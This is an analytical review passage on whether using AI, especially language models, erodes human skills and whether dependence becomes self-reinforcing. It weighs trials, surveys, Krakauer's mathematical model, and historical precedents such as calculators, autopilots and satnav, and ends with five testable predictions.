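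For the experienced doctors, the Norwegian data are compatible with a drop of up to 24% in the odds of finding a polyp. The Polish study estimated a drop of 31% in the odds of finding an adenoma. The results may differ because the Polish doctors were routinely using AI at the time, while the Norwegians had time to readjust after losing it. If so, any loss was temporary. Chance could also explain the difference, since neither study had a randomised control group and neither included more than 20 doctors.

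AI may even help trainees. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained conventionally. But the study included only six doctors and used existing records.

These results may not carry over to language models. A doctor using image recognition still steers the camera and looks at the bowel, much as a pilot using a flight director still moves the controls, but someone who asks a chatbot for a finished report may do almost none of the work. None of these studies measured experienced professionals' unaided skill before and after months of using a language model.

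### Do people rely on AI more because they can do less?

Several papers propose that dependence on AI could keep increasing and become hard to reverse. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a study of students' habits, calls this a cognitive debt cycle but presents it as a possibility rather than a finding. Liu and colleagues propose a loop in which each instant answer makes unaided effort feel more burdensome, even without any loss of ability. Jolakoski and colleagues built a mathematical model in which a stable level of human ability can disappear under certain conditions, but they describe irreversible decline as a hypothesis.

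Repeated surveys of the same people come closest to testing the idea. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) describes a two-wave survey of knowledge workers by Subramanya and colleagues. Heavier users reported more dependence on AI, and people who reported more dependence also thought their skills had faded more. Because the survey relied on people's impressions of their skills, it cannot show that skill fell before use rose.

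Repeated use seems to change habits. Chow reported in Time magazine that the ChatGPT users in Kosmyna's study put in less effort with each essay and were often copying and pasting by the end. In a six-month study at one academic institute, *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), AI use rose most for difficult tasks, reaching 74%. People may have delegated these tasks because they had lost confidence, or because they had learned what AI was good at.

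*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a repeated-use experiment that also measured accuracy. People judged claims over several weeks, with AI help in each session. They were more accurate while they had the help, but their accuracy before receiving it did not detectably improve from session to session. Their accuracy on new claims straight after using the AI declined over the weeks. This pattern is worrying, but these are measures of accuracy, not of whether people went on to ask for more help.

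People may also fail to notice that they have become worse, which would weaken the loop. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with optional AI, then alone again. Those who had asked for AI solved 3.42 puzzles a minute in the last phase, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Their speed while using AI overstated what they could do without it, so anyone judging their own ability by their recent output would have been too optimistic. (Again, weaker solvers may have been the ones who asked for help.)

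### Programmers who would rather not work without it

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, accidentally found some of the clearest evidence of unwillingness to work without AI while trying to measure how much AI speeds up experienced programmers (METR, 2026). From August 2025, it paid 57 programmers, typically with ten years' experience, to work on their own open-source projects. The programmers listed their tasks in advance, and METR randomly selected the tasks on which they could use AI.

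A growing share of developers refused to take part in METR's study because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One finished none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. So many people and tasks were missing that METR no longer trusted its estimate of the speed-up from AI.

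This is strong evidence that developers rely on AI, but weak evidence that they have lost skill. METR attributes the refusals mainly to developers expecting AI to save them a lot of time, and partly to a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand and two with AI, which makes sense for a programmer of any skill level. METR did not test whether anyone had become worse at programming.

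AI tools were also improving quickly. In a survey published in May 2026 (METR, 2026), respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR has doubts about the size of these figures, but if people believe the tools are improving, that alone could explain why they use them more.

### What happens when AI is unavailable

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked heavy users in South Korea to do without language models for four working days and keep a diary. Ten completed the study, most of them students in their twenties. They put tasks off, dropped some and accepted lower standards, for example by sending emails in imperfect English. They also found ordinary web searches surprisingly laborious and misjudged how long their work would take.

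A few interviewees sounded as if they had never learned a skill. One student had only ever done coding assignments with ChatGPT, did not think she could do them alone and had little wish to learn. A junior developer said he could not even catch a bug. These are the most direct descriptions of a possible ratchet among language-model users, because the same person lacks the skill and keeps using the model. But they are a few people's accounts of themselves, and the researchers did not test them.

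Oh and colleagues argue instead that people had reorganised their work around AI, and that the disruption should not count as skill loss. Four days is too short to settle the matter. Without AI, some participants felt that they understood their work better and that it was more their own, and some turned to co-workers and found them more helpful. But participants also felt that everyone else was using AI, so giving it up would put them at a disadvantage whatever their own abilities.

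A larger test came in Italy in spring 2023, when the data-protection authority forced ChatGPT offline for about four weeks. Researchers tracked programmers' activity on GitHub, a site for sharing code. According to *Beyond Code* (2025), the output of newer users fell by 15.2%, while that of more experienced users did not change significantly. Four weeks after the ban ended, the newer users' output had still not fully recovered.

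Dependence on ChatGPT would not by itself explain this, because these users had it back by then and their output should have returned to normal. Something else may have held them back, such as projects they had abandoned in the meantime. An earlier study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), found that programmers released less software during the ban but soon recovered. It also found the effect mainly among people with older accounts and those with few followers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that newcomers suffered most. ChatGPT had also been available for only about four months before the ban, so few people can have lost much skill by using it.

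### Tutoring modes, feedback and supervised exams

The best-tested remedy is an assistant that gives hints instead of answers. Bastani's trial is the main evidence for it, and AI companies now offer similar settings, such as ChatGPT's Study Mode, Gemini's Guided Learning and Claude's Learning Mode. These products may not work as well, because students in the trial could not make the assistant give answers, whereas someone using Study Mode can switch it off. Maier and colleagues also cite research in which withholding answers discouraged weaker learners and made them more dependent on the system.

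Hints can also leave beginners stuck. In a semester-long trial with 329 students, Fan, Alsaiari and colleagues (2026) found that students given specific instructions had about three times the odds of revising their work as students given only prompts to reflect. Combining the two worked best. This result is about revising, though, not what students could later do alone.

Another approach leaves the answers available and tells people how using them may affect their learning. Maier and colleagues tested this with 704 people who practised fractions and then took a test without AI. The assistant gave only guidance unless someone explicitly asked for more. Between problems, some participants saw a message about how much help they had requested so far and what that meant for their learning. The message cut the odds of asking for a complete answer by about half and raised the odds of solving a test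 problem by about 50%.

The researchers also tried awarding ten points for a correct answer obtained alone or with general guidance and one point for a copied answer. They found no evidence that this reward affected behaviour or test results. The message is promising because it is easy to add and restricts nobody. But the experiment was a short online exercise, and people who see such a message every day may learn to ignore it.

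AI can also act as a coach. In a trial by Kumar and colleagues (2026), also summarised by Fan, 968 people practised communicating with empathy while an AI evaluated their attempts and guided them. They improved by nearly one standard deviation on most measures. Because they did the task themselves, using the AI gave them more practice.

The ALEKS data suggest that supervised exams, which worked reasonably well as a limit on calculators in England, are not enough if students use AI for all the work that leads up to them. Supervision stopped students from using AI during the placement test, but they still knew less. Supervised tests do at least reveal the problem. Scores on unsupervised tests went up, so a school that relied on those could conclude that its students were improving.

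Scheduled practice without AI, the remedy closest to a pilot's simulator session, has much less evidence behind it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends that organisations rotate the people who supervise AI agents and set up routines to preserve their skills. These proposals are sensible and based on decades of research into automation, but the paper does not test them.

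### The four questions for language models

Randomised trials in school mathematics, reading and programming show that people who use a language model to get answers can do less on their own shortly afterwards. The effect depends heavily on how they use the model, and in most cases they failed to learn a skill rather than losing one they had. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) proposes defining deskilling as doing worse than one would have done without ever having the help. That definition suits randomised trials, but it does not distinguish a student who learned too little from a doctor who forgot something. The evidence on whether doctors lose skills comes from two small studies, which disagree.

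Researchers do not yet know whether losing skill leads people to use AI more. People are using AI more, feel dependent on it and sometimes refuse to work without it. Better tools, saved time and pressure from colleagues explain much of this, and no study has shown that a person's measured ability fell before their use of AI rose.

Individuals can still go back to working without AI, because books, search engines and colleagues are still available. The early stages of a career may be more vulnerable. Fan cites studies in which firms that adopted AI hired fewer junior staff. If that continues, beginners will have fewer jobs in which to learn by doing simple work, and a firm that later wanted to stop using AI might struggle to find experienced people. But hiring also depends on the economy, and a few years of reduced hiring are easier to reverse than the disappearance of a profession.

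When people lose access to AI, they do worse within minutes and change how they work within days. Researchers have tracked unaided performance for long after sustained AI use in only one group, the Norwegian doctors, who did about as well as before.

Language-model users therefore show dependence, but the evidence does not establish that this dependence can only increase. Nor can it show that dependence has stabilised, since the tools and the ways people use them are still changing. Some schools and universities counter dependence with supervised tests and tutoring modes. At work, people mostly decide for themselves how much to do without AI, and many of the developers METR studied would choose to do very little without it.

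## What makes dependence lock in, and what the precedents predict for language models

Nobody has yet followed the same people from using a tool, to losing a skill, to using the tool more because of the loss. Several researchers have modeled this loop mathematically. Krakauer's model, from July 2026, shows how a few ordinary tendencies could together produce dependence that grows and is hard to reverse, but it fits pilots, drivers and calculator users poorly. Those cases suggest that dependence on language models is more likely to lock in for beginners and institutions than for adults who already have a skill.

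### Krakauer's model

The model tracks two quantities, each between 0 and 1. Competence, written ι (the Greek letter iota), is how well a person performs without the tool. Reliance, written x, is the chance that the person hands any given step of a task to the tool. The two change together:

$$\frac{d\iota}{dt} = r(1-x)(\iota_{\max}-\iota) - \mu x\iota$$

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \beta a\,\sigma(\iota_c-\iota)(1-x) - \big(\alpha(1-a)+\epsilon\big)x$$

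In the first equation, people gain competence from the steps they do themselves and lose it through the steps they hand over. In the second, reliance grows when the tool is available and competence has slipped, and shrinks when the tool is often unavailable. The function σ is an S-shaped curve, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−ku)), so the temptation to use the tool goes from weak to strong as competence falls from well above a threshold to well below it.

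| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline value |
|---|---|---|
| ι | Competence without the tool | Changes over time |
| x | Reliance on the tool | Changes over time |
| a | Availability of the tool, from 0 to 1 | Varied |
| r | How fast practice builds competence | 1.0 |
| μ | How fast offloading erodes competence | 1.2 |
| ι_max | Transparency of the tool, which caps competence | 1.0 |
| β | How strongly availability draws people into relying on the tool | 3.0 |
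| α | How fast people stop relying on a tool that is unavailable | 1.0 |
| ε | How fast people stop relying on it for other reasons | 0.10 |
| ι_c | Competence below which temptation rises sharply | 0.50 |
| k | How sharply it rises | 12 |

Transparency is how much of a tool's workings a user can reproduce mentally. Experienced abacus users can picture the beads and calculate without them, so an abacus is very transparent. A satnav announces the next turn without showing how it chose the route. In Krakauer's model, transparency sets the maximum competence a user can reach through practice.

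Suppose availability is 0.6, as for a tool that is at hand 60% of the time. A person can then settle in either of two states. In the first, competence is 0.99 and the person hands over about 1% of steps. Constant practice keeps the temptation to use the tool low. In the second, competence is 0.19 and the person hands over about 78% of steps, which leaves too little practice to rebuild the skill. A third balance point, at a competence of 0.67, is unstable, so a small change in either direction moves the person toward one of the other two states.

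If availability rises to 0.95, the competent state disappears. People rarely have to manage without the tool, so they rarely drop the habit of using it, and even an expert's competence falls to about 0.04. When availability returns to 0.6, competence recovers only to 0.19, although the same person previously stayed at 0.99 with the same access. Competence stays low until availability drops below about 0.38.

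A competent user becomes dependent once the tool's availability rises above about 0.87, but regains competence only when it falls below about 0.38, a gap known as hysteresis. A beginner with no skill becomes dependent at any availability above about 0.38, so Krakauer recommends teaching arithmetic before calculators and programming before coding assistants.

The trap depends heavily on k, which nobody has measured. With k at 12, temptation climbs from 5% to 95% of its maximum as competence falls from 0.75 to 0.25. If people respond more gradually, the trap can disappear. A calculation from the two equations shows only one resting state at each level of availability when k is 4 or less. Competence would then fall as a tool spread and recover along the same path if the tool became scarce. Krakauer also finds no hysteresis in an extended version where skills are hard enough to learn and maintain,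 and competence there declines smoothly as availability rises.

### How well the model fits the older tools

Krakauer rates the evidence for two stable states as moderate and indirect, and acknowledges that no earlier study measured competence and reliance together in one system. The cases where researchers measured unaided performance raise more specific problems.

Krakauer places automation-dependent airline pilots at the untrained end of the scale, among people who lose a skill even when the tool is only moderately available. But these pilots, from the *Flying the Needles* study, had all been through flight school and were flying for an airline, so they belong at the trained end. There, the model predicts that skill survives until availability passes 0.87 and then almost disappears. The simulator studies found a partial loss of skill, as pilots short of practice flew less precisely but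 most could still land by hand.

The model's key number for satellite navigation is transparency. Krakauer had no data to calculate it, so the figures of 0.25 for GPS and 0.93 for a paper map are estimates. A ceiling of 0.25 keeps every user below the temptation threshold of 0.5, so the model predicts that all of them become dependent, however well they could navigate before. The pooled studies found no significant link between GPS use and wayfinding.

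Because the ceiling applies to all practice, the first equation also oddly predicts that a driver who owns a satnav but never uses it will drift down to a competence of 0.25. Krakauer avoids this contradiction by limiting the model to people who always work with tools, but that makes it a poor guide to what happens when someone stops using them. Drivers also learn from streets and signs, and older people in Magdeburg learned a campus in three weeks by planning their own routes.

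Krakauer says the model explains why adults who mastered arithmetic as children can still do it decades later, since their high initial competence protects them. But in the baseline model, that protection ends at an availability of 0.87. Phones keep a calculator within reach almost all day, and at that level the model predicts that even trained users will lose the skill. This contradicts the informal observation the model is supposed to explain.

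The model also implies that children who get the tool first will become dependent, which does not fit the results of England's CAN project.

Expert users are perhaps the hardest to explain with this model of dependence. In the model, highly competent people delegate almost nothing, because people are tempted to delegate only when their competence slips. But the experienced programmers METR recruited were often unwilling to work without AI, mainly because it saved them time.

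### Evidence for each half of the loop

Experiments support the two halves of the loop separately. For the first half, Liu and colleagues found that people who had used a chatbot for fraction problems did worse when they had to work without it minutes later.

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered studies with 2,691 people. The tasks were simple, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist. In the third study, people did two tasks either alone or with a chatbot, then chose whether to use the chatbot for two easy ones. Those who had started with the chatbot used it on 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone.

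Misjudgement of how much time AI saves explains the difference better than lost skill does. The difference appeared within one session, as in Storm's Google experiment, which is too soon for lost skill to explain it. In the second study, people expected AI to save 56 seconds a task on average, but it saved less than eight. On the easier tasks it made them ten seconds slower, because writing or pasting a prompt took so long. In the third study, people who had just used AI were more likely to think it was the faster option. Yu and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that using AI encourages further use, but not that falling competence causes that further use, which Krakauer's second equation requires.

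The logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* comes closest to varying how available AI help was. Participants earned one point for each puzzle they solved. One group lost 0.1 points for each AI hint, another lost 0.18, and a third had no AI. The 0.1-point group asked for 6.7 hints on average, compared with 3.3 in the 0.18-point group. Between the first and last unaided phases, the number of objects people placed correctly per minute rose by 1.32 in the 0.1-point group, 1.66 in the 0.18-point group and 1.95 in the group without AI.

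The model predicts this order, but the evidence is weak. The comparisons passed only a lenient statistical test, and the groups were equally accurate at the end, although those given hints that were easy to get were slower. Every group improved, so the experiment shows slower learning rather than lost skill. The researchers did not test for hysteresis, which would have required making help scarce again afterwards.

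A full test would raise the tool's availability, lower it again and measure both skill and reliance throughout, with a comparison group. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) explains that the comparison matters because people's skills change anyway with time and practice. A gap between AI users and others can therefore close because the users recover or because the others get worse. The paper adds that competence, reliance and people's ability to judge their own work may change in different directions.

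### What rival models add

In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, Huang and Vishnoi (2026) also assume that practice builds skill and delegation erodes it. But in their model, people delegate more whenever the AI does better than they do, and "better" can include working faster or saving effort. This fits METR's programmers, who may delegate without having lost any skill.

Their most useful result is that skill settles at the same level from any starting point if people always delegate the same share of their tasks. Skill can settle at two different levels only when people vary how much they delegate according to how well the AI is doing. Krakauer's first equation has the same property. A rule that fixes how much people do by hand, such as a compulsory simulator session, would therefore remove the trap in both models, provided someone enforces it.

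Skill could still settle at a low level. If people do 20% of their tasks themselves, Krakauer's baseline rates imply a competence of 0.17, and Huang and Vishnoi's default rates imply 0.11. Real skills seem to last better than that, since most airline pilots can still land by hand even though automation does most of their flying. A little practice probably preserves a well-learned skill better than the models predict.

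In Huang and Vishnoi's model, better AI can lead even people who start out more skilled to slide into dependence. Overestimating the AI has a similar effect, and Yu's participants made this mistake. Learning from the AI's answers only partly offsets the loss of skill. If people learn from those answers as fast as they forget through delegation, those who delegate everything end up with half the AI's skill instead of none.

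Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, predict a sudden collapse in human skill once AI reaches about 85% of human capability. In their equations, people need some existing skill to relearn, so recovery from near zero is extremely slow. The data behind these predictions are thin. Park's team treated a 38% failure rate among pilots as a 38% loss of skill, and inferred a decline of about 30% from a correlation among the 13 Montreal drivers who came back for retesting.

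Park and colleagues also rely on the 17% exam loss in Bastani's classroom trial. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues report that this loss is sensitive to the statistical method used to account for the trial's small number of groups. The slow recovery is also doubtful, at least for individuals, because psychologists who had not typed for years relearned typing faster than they had first learned it.

Jolakoski and colleagues model two linked abilities, reasoning about new problems and accumulated knowledge. In their model, AI can raise or lower both, depending on its assumed effects. They treat irreversible decline as a hypothesis that evidence has not yet settled.

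Most of these equations describe individuals, although institutions provide the best examples of lock-in. Krakauer also models whole populations, which can settle with either nearly everyone relying on the tool or nearly everyone keeping the skill. Krakauer assumes that the tool fails less often as more people depend on it. Satellite navigation may work the other way, since jamming does more damage when nobody has a backup. Trivedi and colleagues list more familiar causes of lock-in, including network effects, habit and infrastructure, the last of which best fits Loran-C.

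### Five differences between the cases

The precedents differ in five ways that seem to affect whether dependence deepens.

| | Autopilots | Drivers' satnavs | Backups for satellite navigation | School calculators | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns the skill first? | Nearly all pilots | Older drivers; many younger ones may not | Navy officers, except for about ten years | Most pupils | Most current professionals; many students do not |
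| Does anyone test it unaided? | Yes, in simulators | No | Partly, in naval courses and through real jamming | Yes, in England at 11 and 16 | Some schools and universities; rarely employers |
| Is failure visible? | Usually, though pilots can misread the automation | Usually | Jamming is; spoofing may not be | Seldom, but calculators rarely fail | Often not, because wrong answers can read well |
| Who pays for practice? | Airlines | Drivers, with their time | Governments | Schools, with lesson time | Schools and employers, if anyone |
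| Does a backup survive? | Yes: manual controls | Yes: signs and maps | Sextants and some beacons do; American Loran-C does not | Yes: pencil, paper and teachers | Books and colleagues do; entry-level jobs are less certain |

Pilots in the United States and schoolchildren in England have the firmest limits on their dependence. For both, an outside body can require unaided work, and an institution pays for the practice. Drivers have neither, but a wrong turn usually does little harm. Five cases are too few to show which feature matters most, and the features are not independent, since testing a skill gives someone a reason to pay for practising it.

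Failures are harder to notice in language models than in the earlier technologies. An autopilot that disconnects sets off an alarm, and a driver who misses a turn soon notices. But a wrong paragraph may look just like a right one, so catching the error takes the same skill the user has delegated.

Nobody tests most language-model users either, and AI developers have paid little attention to the problem. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched leading companies' technical documents from 2022 to 2025 and found that the companies gave far less weight to deskilling and addiction than to hazards such as hate speech or cyberattacks. At the top AI conferences in 2025, about 10 of 18,000 papers were about threats to users' thinking or mental health, and none were about deskilling.

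A keyword search will miss some work, and researchers publish much of the evidence on learning elsewhere. But Chalkidis and Søgaard's explanation is plausible. Regulation gives companies reason to deal with other harms first, and encouraging people to use a product less is unprofitable.

### Is a language model like a calculator?

People who expect little harm from language models often compare them with calculators, which also alarmed teachers but did little damage to average pupils in trials of up to a year. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), that comparison is reassuring when the tool is reliable and people need the skill it replaces only in limited circumstances, because delegation can then be harmless. Long division on a calculator meets both conditions.

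A language model can take over far more than a calculator can. A calculator user still has to work out what a word problem is asking, but a chatbot can do that and write up the answer. In Park and colleagues' model, dependence sets in sooner when AI covers more tasks. But people don't necessarily delegate everything a tool can do. An accountant who uses a chatbot only to polish emails, for example, has handed over no more accounting than one who uses a calculator.

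A calculator gives the right answer if the user presses the right keys, but a language model may answer one question well and a similar one badly. This unreliability could help preserve skill, since people who notice errors have to do some of the work themselves. In Park's simulations, periodic AI failures raised human capability 2.7-fold.

But people have to notice the errors. Few of the students in LaCour's study grew suspicious of a calculator programmed to give wrong answers, and fluent text may be harder to doubt than a number. People can also keep making a tool's mistakes after they stop using it. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe a study in which medical trainees repeated an AI's systematic bias after they stopped receiving its advice, although they were slightly more accurate on the cases it had got right.

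Basic calculators changed little once they were cheap, so schools had decades to decide what pupils should still do by hand. AI is changing much faster. Park and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4 averaged 86% of the human level on four knowledge and professional tests in March 2023, and that its GPT-4.1 averaged 96% in April 2025. A school that decides which writing skills to keep may have to decide again before its pupils leave. Better systems can also make a lost skill matter less, as happened when reliable systems replaced flight engineers. Whether losing the skill is acceptable depends on what happens on the rare occasions when the system fails.

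The best argument that language models could do less harm than calculators is that language models can teach, whereas a calculator cannot explain why an answer is wrong. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, access to an AI assistant raised later unaided scores. MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?* describes a month-long experiment in which 67 people discussed news items with a chatbot and then judged new ones alone. They tended to do better alone after the chatbot had asked focused questions, and worse after it had simply supplied the answer. The researchers did not assign these styles at random, and MIT News notes that the study used only about 50 validated news items. It also quotes one of the researchers on a trade-off between speed and effort, which may put off people who just want the task done.

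Many people's first habits with AI could decide how they use it to learn. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, analysed about 140,000 chatbot sessions from 7,955 users and found that how people interacted with the chatbot settled quickly and depended on their early experience. The study looked at how people expressed themselves, not their skill, but it suggests that someone who begins by asking for finished answers may well keep doing so.

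Finally, nobody licenses the general use of language models. A pilot can lose a licence by failing a test, but nobody tests whether an office worker can still write a report unaided. Calculator users had no licensing body either, but schools and exam boards did much of the same job, and they could do it again for students. Medicine and law have bodies that could require practitioners to do some work unaided, but many other occupations do not.

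The comparison therefore holds for trained people who delegate a narrow task and can check the result, but it is much weaker for beginners who delegate a whole assignment. Even the calculator trials offer little reassurance about students who stop practising writing or programming altogether.

### Five predictions about delegation

The precedents support five predictions about people who delegate work to language models. The percentages are rough judgements of how likely each prediction is to hold over the next five years.

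Students who can get finished answers from a chatbot while learning a skill will perform it worse unaided months later than students who learned without one (about 80% likely). Calculators harmed children who had not yet grasped multiplication, and Barcaui's chatbot users were still behind after 45 days. Researchers could test this prediction by randomly assigning some classes to have such access for a school year, then giving every class a supervised test three months later. The prediction fails if the two groups do equally well. The main reason for doubt is that teachers may keep enough unaided practice in their lessons to prevent the loss, as they did with arithmetic.

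Trained adults who delegate heavily will probably lose some skill but regain most of it within a few months of regular practice, even if they keep using AI for part of their work (about 70% likely). The experienced Norwegian doctors did about as well after using AI as before, and pilots who had recently flown by hand were more precise. To test this prediction, researchers would need to measure professionals' skill before they adopt a language model, after a year of heavy use, and three months after they cut back to using it for half their tasks. A comparison group would do the same work without AI. The prediction would be wrong if the AI users had regained less than half of any skill they lost. In Krakauer's baseline model, with availability at 0.5, their skill would not recover, so the experiment would also test the ratchet directly.

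There is about a 70% chance that people's use of language models will grow mainly because the tools save time, improve and become a habit, and much less because users have lost skill. Among pilots in IATA's survey who said they would leave the automation on when confused, most wanted to reduce their workload, and few mentioned weak flying skills. Researchers could test the prediction by following Huang and Vishnoi's suggestion to give people randomly chosen tasks without AI at regular intervals. Choosing the tasks at random prevents people from keeping only the ones they do best for themselves. The prediction would be wrong if falling scores on those tasks predicted later increases in delegation and explained more of the growth than better tools or time saved.

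Where dependence becomes hard to reverse, the usual cause will be that an institution has closed a training route, cut a job or scrapped a backup (about 75%). The clearest precedents are the American Loran-C network and the flight engineer's job. One test could be to compare firms that have stopped training juniors with similar firms that still train them, when an outage or a new rule forces both to work without AI. If the firms that stopped training restored normal work just as quickly and cheaply, lost training routes would matter less than the precedents suggest. Retired staff and outside courses could make recovery easier than it looks, as a surviving textbook and a sailing team did for the US Navy.

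Advice to practise without AI will probably have little effect unless someone also schedules the practice or tests the skill (about 80% likely). The FAA's alerts encouraged hand-flying without requiring it, and years later many pilots still never flew an approach with all the automation off. An employer could test this prediction by randomly assigning teams to receive advice alone, a weekly session without AI, or neither. The prediction is wrong if advice alone improves unaided performance as much as the sessions do. In Maier's short online experiment, a brief message about how much help people had requested improved their later scores, which is some evidence against the prediction.
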